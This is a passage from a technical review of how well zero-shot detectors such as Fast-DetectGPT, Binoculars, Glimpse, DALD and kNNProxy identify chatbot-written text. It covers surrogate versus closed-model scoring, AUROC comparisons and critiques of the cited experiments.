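The tests in *AdaDetectGPT* are harder in one respect. The chatbot received the first 120 tokens of a human text and added up to 200 more, and the detector saw a mixture of human and machine writing. Each dataset supplied 500 human texts and 500 machine ones. The AUROCs for unaltered surrogates were:

| Source and method | News | Stories | Reviews | Essays | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
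| GPT-4o, likelihood | 0.519 | 0.766 | 0.843 | 0.785 | 0.728 |
| GPT-4o, Fast-DetectGPT | 0.905 | 0.959 | 0.985 | 0.980 | 0.957 |
| GPT-4o, Binoculars | 0.902 | 0.957 | 0.984 | 0.978 | 0.955 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, likelihood | 0.678 | 0.750 | 0.713 | 0.616 | 0.689 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, Fast-DetectGPT | 0.902 | 0.936 | 0.977 | 0.961 | 0.944 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, Binoculars | 0.901 | 0.939 | 0.975 | 0.960 | 0.944 |

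Here the adjustment for context improved results by more than 0.2, the opposite of what happened with Qwen3-8B on EvoBench. The study also covers Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025. Fast-DetectGPT was the strongest existing method overall across the three chatbots.

The long human opening is also a second possible explanation for the low scores that *AdaDetectGPT* reports for Fast-DetectGPT on open models. If more than a third of each machine passage is human writing, detection should suffer whatever the sampling settings, even when the detector uses the source model's own probabilities.

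On text from GPT-5-chat, from August 2025, Fast-DetectGPT did worse, reaching at best 0.85 on news and 0.70 on stories. This may be because of the surrogates rather than because chatbots have become harder to detect. All three surrogates in that test were Qwen models or derived from one, and Jiang and colleagues also found Fast-DetectGPT unusually weak on stories with a Qwen surrogate, using text from older chatbots. Telling the two explanations apart would require scoring GPT-5-chat's text with the Falcon or Gemma pair as well.

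Van Nuenen's rewritten stories come from even newer models, all from 2026: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These rewrites are weak evidence about text that the models write from scratch.

### From test passages to everyday use

Many of the highest scores come from the setup that Bao and colleagues used, in which a chatbot continues 30 tokens of human text and each test has 150 human and 150 machine passages. With samples of that size, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.026, so the true value could easily be 0.75 or 0.85. Averaging over three datasets reduces the standard error to about 0.015. These figures cover only chance variation in which passages the researchers sampled, and they apply only if the detector is used on similar passages.

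In everyday use, people often ask a chatbot for an essay, specify a tone, paste in notes or have it improve their own draft. *DetectAnyLLM* (2025) tests the last of these uses with a benchmark that includes commercial models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash. In three of its comparisons, Fast-DetectGPT had AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.85 on text that a model generated from an opening, but only 0.59 to 0.66 on human text that a model had polished or rewritten. At a 5% false positive rate, recall fell from about 40% to between 9% and 17%. The drop is partly due to a harder task, since a polished draft keeps much of its author's wording, and not only to the surrogate.

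The human opening weakens the signal, because its 30 tokens make up about 15% of the supposed machine text in a 150-word passage (roughly 200 tokens). But it also makes detection easier by giving every machine passage a human counterpart on the same subject and in the same genre, which removes much of the variation in surprisal that has nothing to do with authorship. A teacher checking a single essay has no such counterpart to compare it with.

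An average of AUROCs computed separately for each dataset can be too optimistic about a detector in general use, which applies one threshold to all text. Each AUROC compares human and chatbot text of the same kind, such as news with news, and never a chatbot's story with a person's biomedical abstract. If human abstracts score as more machine-like than chatbot stories, every dataset could have a high AUROC even though no single threshold works for all of them.

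Bao and colleagues also chose a sampling temperature of 0.8 to get varied, creative text, but an ordinary chat window may use a different temperature.

Two sets of results in *DetectZoo* show how much the details of a test matter. Both use Fast-DetectGPT to distinguish GPT-4o text from human-written XSum news articles, but the AUROC is 0.92 in one and 0.60 in the other. Differences in the prompts, text lengths or surrogates could explain the gap. A buyer who saw only the first figure would badly overestimate how well the method works in the second test.

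Nearly all of this evidence concerns English prose. Zeng and colleagues ran Fast-DetectGPT on German passages by GPT-4 and got an AUROC of 0.881, a respectable score for surrogates trained mostly on English. The AUROC was 0.684 on GPT-4's solutions to 150 programming tasks.

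## Comparisons with the closed model's own probabilities

Companies have let outsiders submit text to a few closed models, mostly OpenAI's, and get back the probability of each token. Researchers can then compare how well the closed model and a surrogate score text, as they do with open models.

### GPT-3 as its own detector

In 2023, Mitchell and colleagues ran DetectGPT with GPT-3 scoring its own text. They used 150 passages from each of three datasets instead of their usual 500 to limit the cost of API queries. The later Fast-DetectGPT experiments took new GPT-3 text from the same datasets and scored it with surrogates. The AUROCs were:

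| Score and scoring model | News | Stories | Biomedical answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, GPT-3 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Likelihood, GPT-Neo | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| DetectGPT, GPT-3 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| DetectGPT, GPT-Neo | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Fast-DetectGPT, GPT-J and GPT-Neo | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.87 |

Plain likelihood worked about as well with GPT-Neo as with GPT-3 itself. DetectGPT's score fell by about 0.08 on average with a surrogate, roughly as much as it did on open models, and the whole drop came from stories and biomedical answers. On news and stories, Fast-DetectGPT with surrogates did better than DetectGPT with GPT-3's own probabilities, but it did much worse on biomedical answers.

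The two sets of passages were different samples, so small gaps in this table mean little. The sets were probably about equally hard to detect, because each of OpenAI's two trained classifiers for GPT-2 text had AUROCs on the two sets that were within about 0.02 of each other.

Mitchell and colleagues also had Jurassic-2 Jumbo, a closed model from AI21 Labs, score its own text. Detection by likelihood had AUROCs of 0.55 to 0.67, compared with 0.77 to 0.84 for DetectGPT.

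### Rebuilding a distribution from a few probabilities

Nobody could run Fast-DetectGPT directly on GPT-3's probabilities. The method needs the probability of every token in the vocabulary at each position, and the API returned only a few. *Glimpse* presents a way to estimate the rest:

1. Send the passage to the API and ask for the probability of each of its tokens, plus the five highest probabilities at each position.
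2. Subtract the total of those five from 1 to find how much probability is left.
3. Spread the remainder over the lower ranks along a falling curve.
4. Compute Fast-DetectGPT's score from the real probabilities of the passage's tokens and the estimated distributions.

When one model does both the sampling and the scoring in Fast-DetectGPT, the mean and variance depend only on the list of probabilities, so the method doesn't require the identities of the lower-ranked tokens. This shortcut works only for the single-model version, because a separate sampling model would require matching tokens between the two models.

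The simplest curve is geometric, which means that each probability is a fixed multiple, λ, of the one above it. If p₅ is the fifth-highest probability and r is the remainder, then approximately:

λ = r / (p₅ + r)

Suppose the top five probabilities are 0.40, 0.20, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04. They add up to 0.80, which leaves 0.20 for the remaining tokens, so λ is 0.20 / 0.24, or about 0.83. The sixth token gets a probability of 0.033, the seventh 0.028 and the eighth 0.023, and the whole tail adds up to 0.20.

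The estimated entropy is then 2.08 nats, with 1.22 from the top five tokens and 0.86 from the tail. If the passage contains the second-ranked token, whose surprisal is 1.61, that token adds 0.47 to the numerator of the curvature. Without the tail, it would add −0.39 and count as evidence of a human author. In *Glimpse*, leaving out the tail lowered the average AUROC with GPT-3.5 from 0.963 to 0.931.

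The paper also tests a Zipfian curve, which falls with rank much as word frequencies do in a language, and a small neural network trained on GPT-Neo's complete distributions. The choice among the three versions made little difference. With GPT-3.5 as the scorer, their average AUROCs in the main test were between 0.944 and 0.954.

### Closed and open models as scorers

That test used text by five closed models: ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The closed scorers were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two OpenAI models without chat tuning, Babbage and Davinci. All four scored text with Fast-DetectGPT and a geometric tail, while the open scorers used their complete probability distributions.

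| Scoring model | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.974 | 0.965 | 0.962 | 0.982 | 0.895 | 0.955 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.977 | 0.941 | 0.958 | 0.969 | 0.924 | 0.954 |
| Davinci | 0.976 | 0.913 | 0.961 | 0.974 | 0.860 | 0.937 |
| Babbage | 0.976 | 0.897 | 0.944 | 0.970 | 0.808 | 0.919 |
| GPT-J and GPT-Neo | 0.949 | 0.900 | 0.926 | 0.947 | 0.807 | 0.906 |
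| Llama-3-8B | 0.780 | 0.727 | 0.821 | 0.851 | 0.755 | 0.787 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.766 | 0.686 | 0.781 | 0.812 | 0.684 | 0.746 |
| Phi-2 | 0.763 | 0.574 | 0.696 | 0.745 | 0.616 | 0.679 |

A model scores text from its own line in only two cells, GPT-3.5 on ChatGPT and GPT-4 on GPT-4. Even in these, the release that scored the text may not be the one that wrote it. Scoring with the closed model instead of GPT-J and GPT-Neo raised the AUROC from 0.949 to 0.977 on ChatGPT's text and from 0.900 to 0.965 on GPT-4's. These differences are the most direct estimates of how much AUROC Fast-DetectGPT loses on chatbot text by using a surrogate.

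On ChatGPT's text, Babbage did as well as GPT-3.5, so the scoring model did not need to match ChatGPT closely. *Glimpse* lists Babbage at 1.3 billion parameters, about half the size of GPT-Neo. On the Claude and Gemini texts, OpenAI's models were also surrogates, but GPT-3.5 still beat GPT-J and GPT-Neo by 0.117 on Gemini.

The test pooled news, stories and biomedical answers, so each AUROC also covers comparisons between different types of text. On GPT-4's text, pooling lowered the AUROC of Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-J and GPT-Neo only slightly, from an average of 0.906 across the three separate datasets to 0.900. It lowered the AUROC of likelihood with GPT-Neo more, from 0.821 to 0.769. Averaging the separate AUROCs therefore overstates how well plain likelihood would work with a single threshold.

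The closed scorers' thresholds also carried over better between sources. With a threshold chosen on ChatGPT's text, GPT-J and GPT-Neo classified 82% of texts correctly on average across the five sources and 69% in the Gemini test. GPT-3.5 classified 90% and 86% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

Likelihood gives a cleaner comparison of the models themselves, because it needs neither a second model nor an estimated tail. Its average AUROC was 0.837 with GPT-Neo and 0.873 with GPT-3.5, but the advantage depended on the type of text. On ChatGPT's output, the results were:

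| Scoring model | News | Stories | Biomedical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 0.958 | 0.974 | 0.878 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.920 | 0.993 | 0.954 |

GPT-Neo did better on news from all five sources, with a lead of 0.15 on GPT-4's articles. GPT-3.5 may have learned more of the names and events in published news, which would make the human articles more predictable to it. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

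### The effect of the scoring prompt

GPT-4 was good at detecting its own text only when the passage came after a suitable prompt. The prompt described the model as a writing assistant and introduced the passage as an example of an article. On GPT-4's text, the average AUROC was 0.968 with the best prompt and 0.729 with none. The surrogates, GPT-J and GPT-Neo, did better than GPT-4 without a prompt, reaching 0.906 on the same datasets.

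With GPT-3.5 as the scorer, adding a short prompt raised the figure from 0.907 to 0.959. Babbage and Davinci, which lack chat tuning, were less sensitive to the prompt. A chat model's probabilities depend heavily on the conversational context, and an essay with no introduction is an unusual way to start a conversation.

*Glimpse* compared the prompts on the same three datasets it used for its main results. The figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may therefore be slightly too high, since a user with new kinds of text would not know which prompt works best.

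### Why newer open models did worse

*Glimpse* suggests that surrogates do poorly on text from recent chatbots because a small surrogate's distribution differs from a large source model's. That doesn't explain why Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-2 did much worse than the older and weaker GPT-J and GPT-Neo.

The comparison is not quite fair, because GPT-J supplied the alternative tokens for GPT-Neo to score, while each newer model did both. Two results suggest this is not the main reason for the difference in results. Babbage also did both and reached 0.919. On GPT-3's text, GPT-J alone averaged 0.852, only 0.018 below the pair.

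But the good results with the Gemma pair in *AdaDetectGPT* suggest that newer models may benefit more from being paired with a second model. To settle this, someone would have to run Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same texts, each both alone and with its tuned version.

Another possible cause is chatbot text in the newer models' training data. A surrogate that has learned to expect a chatbot's usual phrasing would give it low surprisal, but the entropy of the surrogate's predictions would also be low, so single-model Fast-DetectGPT could measure almost no difference between the two. Learning to predict chatbot text better could therefore make a surrogate worse at detecting it.

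### Does a larger scorer help?

*Glimpse* presents its results as a reply to Mireshghallah and colleagues' argument for small surrogates. Its larger closed models did better than Babbage on average. But those results used Fast-DetectGPT, whereas small surrogates had their main advantage with the perturbation discrepancy.

Babbage and Davinci are the best pair for judging the effect of size, because neither had chat tuning. Davinci, which the paper lists at 175 billion parameters, had an average AUROC 0.018 higher than Babbage's. Most of that gain came from Gemini, and there was none on ChatGPT. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did better than Davinci, but their chat tuning and prompts could be the reason. Among the open models, the larger and newer ones did worse. These results show that a large model can work well with Fast-DetectGPT, but they don't establish that its size is the reason.

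The smallest closed model was also the best on reworded text. After a paraphrasing model changed much of the vocabulary in ChatGPT's output, Fast-DetectGPT caught these shares of it at a 1% false positive rate:

| Scoring model | Share of paraphrased texts caught |
|---|---|
| Babbage | 54% |
| GPT-J and GPT-Neo | 51% |
| Davinci | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 | 25% |

The paraphraser often replaced common words with rare ones and made the text less readable, so these figures may not apply to more skilful rewriting. Each figure also depends on one or two texts, because each dataset has only 150 human texts.

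### Results in other languages

The paper then tested ChatGPT text in six other languages, with 150 human and 150 machine texts in each. The AUROCs for Fast-DetectGPT were:

| Scoring model | Chinese | Russian | Urdu | Indonesian | Arabic | Bulgarian | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.991 | 0.856 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.977 |
| Davinci | 0.994 | 0.803 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.984 | 0.937 |
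| Babbage | 0.981 | 0.767 | 0.989 | 0.986 | 0.992 | 0.963 | 0.895 |
| GPT-J and GPT-Neo | 0.932 | 0.816 | 0.963 | 0.988 | 0.912 | 0.942 | 0.886 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.873 | 0.798 | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.928 | 0.972 | 0.871 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.535 | 0.707 | 0.997 | 0.969 | 0.840 | 0.899 | 0.806 |

*Glimpse* suggests that detection was worse in Russian because the models had seen too little Russian in training. The other columns don't support that explanation well. Qwen2.5-7B comes from the Chinese company Alibaba, yet it performed close to chance on Chinese. GPT-Neo was trained mainly on English text but reached 0.93 on Chinese and 0.96 on Urdu.

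The type of writing also varied with the language. The Chinese texts were answers to questions, the Arabic ones were Wikipedia-style, and the Urdu, Indonesian and Bulgarian ones were news. Near-perfect scores from a surrogate with little ability in a language could also come from a simpler difference between the human and machine texts than word choice, such as length.

### Closer probabilities and better detection

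*Glimpse* also measured how accurate its estimated distributions were. This required a model whose complete distribution is public, so it used GPT-Neo in place of a closed model to score news articles written by GPT-4. The KL divergence between the real and estimated distributions fell as the method used more of the top probabilities. The neural network gave the most accurate estimates and the geometric curve the least accurate.

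The geometric curve nevertheless detected machine text as well as the other two or better. Within each estimation method, a smaller divergence went with a higher AUROC for Fast-DetectGPT and for average log rank. For average rank, a larger divergence went with a higher AUROC, and the estimated distributions outperformed the real ones. An error in the probabilities can help detection if it pushes human and machine scores further apart.

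This divergence measures how far GPT-Neo is from an approximation of GPT-Neo, not from GPT-4, so it can't show whether surrogates closer to the source model detect that model's text better.

A more direct test of how well the surrogate matches the closed model would be to score many passages with both and correlate the results. GPT-3 and GPT-Neo split text into tokens the same way, so researchers could have compared their probabilities token by token while GPT-3's API returned them. Neither the GPT-3 experiments nor *Glimpse* reports such a correlation, or one between GPT-2's perplexity and a chatbot's own.

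### Surrogates for a closed model's confidence

Related research uses an open model's probabilities to predict whether a closed model's answer is correct. AUROC here means the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one.

Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023), in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, gave GPT-4 and Llama 2 questions from 12 datasets. They used the probability that Llama 2 gave to its own answer as the confidence in GPT-4's answer, even when the two answers differed. This had an average AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.65 when GPT-4 stated its confidence in words. Combining the two gave 0.70. The surrogate helped much more with GPT-3.5, raising the AUROC from 0.51 to 0.71, because GPT-3.5's stated confidence was barely better than chance.

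Llama 2 70B was a better surrogate than the 13B version, and its correct answers correlated more strongly with GPT-4's (0.39 versus 0.19). These correlations are between right and wrong answers, not probabilities, so they show that Llama 2 and GPT-4 tend to miss some of the same questions. Shrivastava and colleagues conclude that surrogates can estimate a closed model's internal confidence, but they could not check this against GPT-4's probabilities, which they could not observe.

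Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation*, tried to predict which of Llama 2 70B's answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, were correct. They could inspect this model's own outputs, and the best score based on them had an AUROC of 0.72. An unaltered Llama 3 surrogate with 3 billion parameters reached 0.78, and training it to imitate the larger model's answers raised that to 0.80. On GPT-4's answers, the same surrogate scored 0.78 before such training and 0.81 after it.

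When the larger model was Qwen3-32B and the questions were general trivia, the trained surrogate scored 0.69, below the 0.75 from the model's own outputs. On TruthfulQA, however, the surrogate was clearly more useful than the probabilities it replaces, so its success cannot be evidence that it reproduces them.

In *Proxy Confidence*, Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026) apply the idea to AI agents that call software tools. An open model scores the details of each call, such as the amount of a refund. For two closed models that gave nearly the same call every time, the open model's scores predicted correct calls with AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.77, compared with only 0.57 to 0.62 for checking whether repeated attempts agreed.

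One of their scores subtracts the log probability that the same details would have without the user's request, which removes some of the advantage of values that are probable in any context. A detector cannot make this correction because it does not have the chatbot's prompt. In some tests, Zhao and colleagues found that calls with a higher likelihood were more often wrong, because the surrogate assigned a higher probability to a common value than to the unusual one the task needed. As with machine-text detection, one has to check the direction of the score on known examples.

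### Which APIs still return probabilities

An API can return probabilities for the tokens that a model generates or for text that the user supplies. Detection needs probabilities for supplied text, which APIs now rarely return. Shrivastava and colleagues found in November 2023 that GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 returned no probabilities, although OpenAI's older text-davinci-003 did. *Glimpse* later scored supplied text with certain releases of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through Microsoft's Azure service, which offered each release only in particular regions. In 2026, Wong and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's API no longer returned the GPT-4 probabilities that *Glimpse* relied on.

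Access to the probabilities of generated tokens lasted longer. The experiments in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Universal Verification* (2025) obtained them from GPT-4o through Azure.

*SiPaKosa* (2026), which presents a collection of Buddhist texts in Sinhala and Pali, appears to contradict this account. The paper reports exact perplexities of supplied sentences under GPT-4o and three other OpenAI models. It describes using a setting that, in OpenAI's chat interface, returns probabilities for the model's reply. If the probabilities came from that interface, the figures measure how predictable the replies were rather than how predictable the supplied sentences were.

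Later papers describe limited access to probabilities of either kind. *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) reports that many closed models, including GPT models, do not return log probabilities through their APIs, and Zhao and colleagues say the same of the leading chat APIs. These accounts come from researchers, not from the companies' documentation, so some models or customers may be exceptions.

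Companies could support detection without releasing full probability distributions. Fast-DetectGPT's developers suggested in 2023 that a provider's API could return just the curvature of a submitted passage, which would require little extra computation. The provider would also know which prompt format suits its model, though not which prompt produced a particular essay.

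## Experiments that bring the surrogate closer to the source

Distribution alignment moves the surrogate's probabilities towards the source's. If a mismatch between the two models causes detection errors, alignment should reduce those errors. A complete test of this would measure both how much closer the probabilities get and how much better the scores separate chatbot text from human text. With closed chatbots, researchers can usually measure only the separation, so an improvement may have a cause other than the closer match.

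### Fine-tuning on a chatbot's replies

DALD, the method of Zeng and colleagues, has four steps:

1. Collect about 5,000 prompts and the target chatbot's replies. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, these came from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, filtered by date to match the exact release under test. For Claude 3 Opus, the researchers sent WildChat prompts to the model themselves.
2. Freeze the surrogate's weights and attach low-rank adapters. The main surrogate was Llama-2-7B.
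3. Train the adapters to predict each token of a reply from the prompt and the reply so far. Errors on the prompt's own tokens do not count.
4. Run Fast-DetectGPT with the adapted surrogate.

A low-rank adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to one of the model's weight matrices. The adapters used here have rank 16, so an adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 131,072 weights, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself. Training took less than 10 minutes on four GPUs.

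The best-known result is a rise in AUROC from 0.818 to 0.979 on GPT-4's biomedical answers. The lower figure comes from GPT-J and GPT-Neo, and the higher one from a trained Llama-2-7B. Training raised Llama-2-7B's own AUROC from 0.800 to 0.979. The gain is too large to be chance, and a repeat with 500 texts of each kind gave 0.983.

Other detectors also improved on the same answers. DetectGPT went from 0.529 to 0.703, and DNA-GPT, which compares the end of a passage with endings that a model writes for it, went from 0.895 to 0.988.

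In the invented Chatbot A example, scoring with the chatbot's own probabilities instead of the surrogate's widened the gap in expected curvature between chatbot and human text from 0.81 to 1.47. The gain came entirely from the human text, which was much more surprising under the chatbot's narrower predictions. Any change that penalises human wording more than chatbot wording will widen the gap, even if it doesn't bring the surrogate closer to the chatbot that wrote the text.

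There is little direct evidence that alignment makes a surrogate match its source. Zeng and colleagues plotted the curvature of human and machine biomedical passages under GPT-2, Llama 3 and a GPT-2 aligned to Llama 3. GPT-2's histograms were far from Llama 3's before alignment and similar to them afterwards. But curvature is a single number per passage, so two models can have similar histograms and still assign different probabilities to most tokens, or even give their highest scores to different passages. Because Llama 3 is an open model, Zeng and colleagues could have compared the scores passage by passage, which would have been more informative.

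The paper also tests Llama-2-7B after aligning it to each of three open source models. Alignment raised the AUROC for Mistral-7B's text from 0.688 to 0.773 on biomedical answers and from 0.793 to 0.882 on news, but this text remained harder to detect than the closed chatbots'. The paper does not report a white-box test, in which Mistral would score its own text. Such a test would show whether the remaining errors come from a mismatch between the two models or from text that is hard to detect under any model.

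### Which surrogates gain, and from how much text

The size of the gain depended heavily on the surrogate. These are AUROCs on Claude 3 text, before and after training on 5,000 replies:

| Surrogate | Biomedical answers | News | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.888 → 0.942 | 0.913 → 0.977 | 0.924 → 0.996 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.776 → 0.910 | 0.939 → 0.989 | 0.883 → 0.997 |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 0.890 → 0.900 | 0.983 → 0.985 | 0.945 → 0.952 |

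GPT-Neo was the best surrogate on average before alignment and the worst after it. It had little room to improve on news but more on biomedical answers. Alignment may have helped it less because GPT-J still supplied the alternative tokens. The unaltered GPT-Neo figures match those the paper reports for the GPT-J and GPT-Neo pair, and if only GPT-Neo received adapters, half of the detector was unchanged. GPT-Neo may also be too weak to learn much from 5,000 replies.

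The researchers trained Llama 2 and Llama 3 on different numbers of GPT-4 replies to find out how much training text the method needs. Between 500 and 1,000 replies were enough to match the Fast-DetectGPT baseline, and performance levelled off at around 2,000. DALD's theorem would require far more texts than this for a close match at every token. The surrogate probably learns a few broad patterns in GPT-4's writing quickly, such as favourite phrases and a narrower choice of words.

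### One aligned surrogate for several chatbots

If the benefit comes from matching one particular source, then a surrogate aligned to GPT-4 should work less well on Claude's text than one aligned to Claude. Zeng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on different mixtures, always with about 5,000 texts in total:

| Text | Unaltered | Trained on the same chatbot | Trained on GPT-4 only | Trained on all three |
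|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, biomedical | 0.905 | 0.985 | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| GPT-4, biomedical | 0.800 | 0.979 | 0.979 | 0.981 |
| GPT-4, news | 0.707 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| GPT-4, stories | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Claude 3, biomedical | 0.888 | 0.994 | 0.988 | 0.986 |
| Claude 3, news | 0.914 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Claude 3, stories | 0.925 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

On Claude's biomedical answers, training on GPT-4 text produced 94% as much gain as training on Claude text. The small remaining difference may be noise. Elsewhere the paper reports both 0.963 and 0.942 for what appears to be the same test, with Llama-2-7B trained on Claude's replies, so results varied more between runs than between training sources.

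The surrogate trained on the June 2023 release of GPT-4 also worked on later OpenAI models, with an AUROC above 0.97 on every GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o release tested. It reached 0.991 on biomedical answers by GPT-3.5-1106, the release on which the unaltered detector's performance had dropped sharply.

The researchers conclude that the closed models have similar distributions. A weaker claim would explain the results equally well, namely that the chatbots share writing patterns that distinguish them from people, and the surrogate learned those patterns. Under either explanation, someone checking an essay would not need to know which chatbot to suspect, but there is also less reason to match a specific source.

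The benefit also extended to unfamiliar kinds of text. On GPT-4's solutions to programming tasks, the AUROC rose from 0.684 to 0.908. On six kinds of writing from RAID, the AUROC was between 0.957 and 1.000, compared with 0.855 to 0.913 for unaltered surrogates. After the researchers trained the surrogate on 1,000 German replies from GPT-4, the AUROC for German rose from 0.881 to 0.996.

### Looking up what a chatbot wrote next

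kNNProxy, the method of Wong and colleagues, leaves the surrogate's weights alone and corrects its predictions with stored examples. It adapts an earlier technique for improving language models, and "kNN" stands for k nearest neighbours. To build the store, software runs the surrogate over a large amount of chatbot text. At each position it saves the surrogate's hidden state, a list of numbers that represents the context, together with the token that the chatbot wrote next.

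The detector then does the following at each position of a suspect passage:

1. Compute the surrogate's hidden state and find the k stored states nearest to it.
2. Give each neighbour a weight that falls with its distance.
3. Add up the weights of neighbours that have the same next token, which gives a distribution over tokens.
4. Mix this distribution with the surrogate's own.

With dⱼ for the distance to neighbour j and τ for a setting that controls how fast the weights fall:

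wⱼ = exp(−dⱼ/τ) / Σᵢ exp(−dᵢ/τ)

n(v | cₜ) = sum of wⱼ over the neighbours whose next token is v

q′(v | cₜ) = λ · q(v | cₜ) + (1 − λ) · n(v | cₜ)

Suppose that the context is "It is important to" and that the four nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 1, 2 and 3. Their next tokens are "note", "note", "consider" and "remember". With τ = 1, λ = 0.5 and invented probabilities for the surrogate, the result is:

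| Next token | Surrogate | Neighbours | Mixture | Change in log probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| note | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.45 | +1.50 |
| consider | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 | +0.68 |
| remember | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.39 |
| keep | 0.05 | 0 | 0.025 | −0.69 |

A passage with "note" now looks much more machine-like, and one with "keep" looks less machine-like. A token that appears in none of the neighbours always loses the same amount, −log λ, whoever wrote it.

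In the last step, clipping, the detector replaces any log probability below a floor, such as −7.5, with the floor itself before averaging. A rare surname with a log probability of −14 would lower the average of a 50-token passage by 0.28, but only by 0.15 after clipping. This limits the influence of a few unlikely tokens and does not depend on the source model.

### A passage about health care in Kenya

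The question about health care in Kenya, on which the unaltered Falcon-7B ranked the answers in the wrong order, shows the effect of retrieval. These are the average log-likelihoods:

| Answer | Without retrieval | With retrieval | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | −2.660 | −3.349 | −0.689 |
| GPT-4 | −2.705 | −2.994 | −0.289 |

Retrieval put GPT-4's answer ahead by 0.355, but it made both answers less predictable to the surrogate. By the cross-entropy identity, GPT-4's text should on average become more predictable as the surrogate's distribution moves closer to GPT-4's. One passage cannot show what happens on average, but here retrieval improved the ranking without any sign that the surrogate had moved closer to GPT-4.

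The mixing formula may explain this. If λ were 0.5 throughout and the neighbours never contained the human writer's next token, the human answer would lose 0.693 per token, close to the 0.689 it actually lost. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because λ varies from token to token and some of the human's words surely did appear among the neighbours. Still, retrieval seems to have imposed a nearly uniform penalty, which GPT-4's answer partly recovered wherever the stored text contained the same wording.

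### The error bound

Wong and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the neighbours' distribution can be from the source's. With probability at least 1 − δ:

Σᵥ |p(v) − n(v)| ≤ L·R + V · √( log(2V/δ) / (2K) )

The first term covers the error from using contexts that are similar but not identical. R is the weighted average distance to the neighbours, and L limits how quickly the source's predictions can change as the context changes. The second term covers sampling error, since each neighbour supplies only one token. K is the effective number of neighbours, 1/Σwⱼ², which equals k when all the weights are equal. V is the size of the vocabulary.

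The bound guarantees nothing in any realistic setting. The sum on the left can never exceed 2, because each distribution adds up to 1. With Falcon's vocabulary of about 65,000 tokens, δ = 0.05 and 1,024 equally weighted neighbours, the most the paper tested, the second term alone is about 5,500. Bringing it below 2 would take almost 8 billion neighbours, but the largest store had 6 million entries.

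The factor V appears because the proof bounds the error for a single token, then allows every token in the vocabulary to have an error that large. In practice, most tokens have almost no probability and can add almost no error. If the source chose evenly among 10 tokens and the neighbours' contexts were equivalent, the expected error from 1,024 equally weighted neighbours would be only about 0.1. A bound that accounted for these low-probability tokens could be useful.

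The theorem also assumes that the stored tokens come from the source in question, so it doesn't apply to Claude's text when the store contains GPT-4's.

The researchers use the bound mainly as a guide to settings. At each position they choose k and τ to minimise c·R + 1/√K, where c is a constant, and they rely more on retrieval where this quantity is low relative to the passage's median. As a result, λ centres on 0.5 even in a passage whose subject is missing from the store, where it would be safer to ignore the neighbours. Adapting the settings this way added about 0.005 to the best result with fixed settings.

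### Results on Mix8

For Mix8, the eight-chatbot benchmark, the store contained GPT-4 replies from WildChat. The average AUROCs were:

| Detector | Unaltered | With DALD | With kNNProxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.893 (GPT-J and GPT-Neo) | 0.923 (Llama 2) | 0.954 (Falcon pair) |
| Binoculars | 0.974 (Falcon pair) | 0.866 (Llama 2) | 0.990 (Falcon pair) |

Comparing Binoculars with and without kNNProxy is the cleaner test, because the Falcon models stay the same. With kNNProxy, the AUROC rose on all eight chatbots. The largest gain was on Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 0.920 to 0.975, although the store contained no Gemini text. The scoring formula may have changed too. The original Binoculars formula divides one average by the other, but the kNNProxy version, as printed, exponentiates both averages before dividing, which ranks texts by the difference between the averages.

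For Fast-DetectGPT, both the surrogate and the alignment changed, so the rise from 0.893 to 0.954 has at least two possible causes. The evidence conflicts on how the unaltered Falcon pair would have scored. In *AdaDetectGPT*, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars scored almost the same, apparently with the same pair of models, which suggests the unaltered pair would score near 0.97. If so, kNNProxy made Fast-DetectGPT slightly worse. But an ablation by Wong and colleagues gave an AUROC of 0.810 with retrieval switched off, which suggests kNNProxy improved it substantially. Running Fast-DetectGPT with the unaltered Falcon pair on Mix8 would resolve the conflict.

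The DALD result for Binoculars, 0.866, is weaker evidence against alignment than it looks, because this comparison too changes the models, from Falcon to Llama 2, and there is no figure for Binoculars with an unaltered Llama 2 pair. Falcon may suit Binoculars better. The result does show that alignment cannot make every surrogate suitable for every detector.

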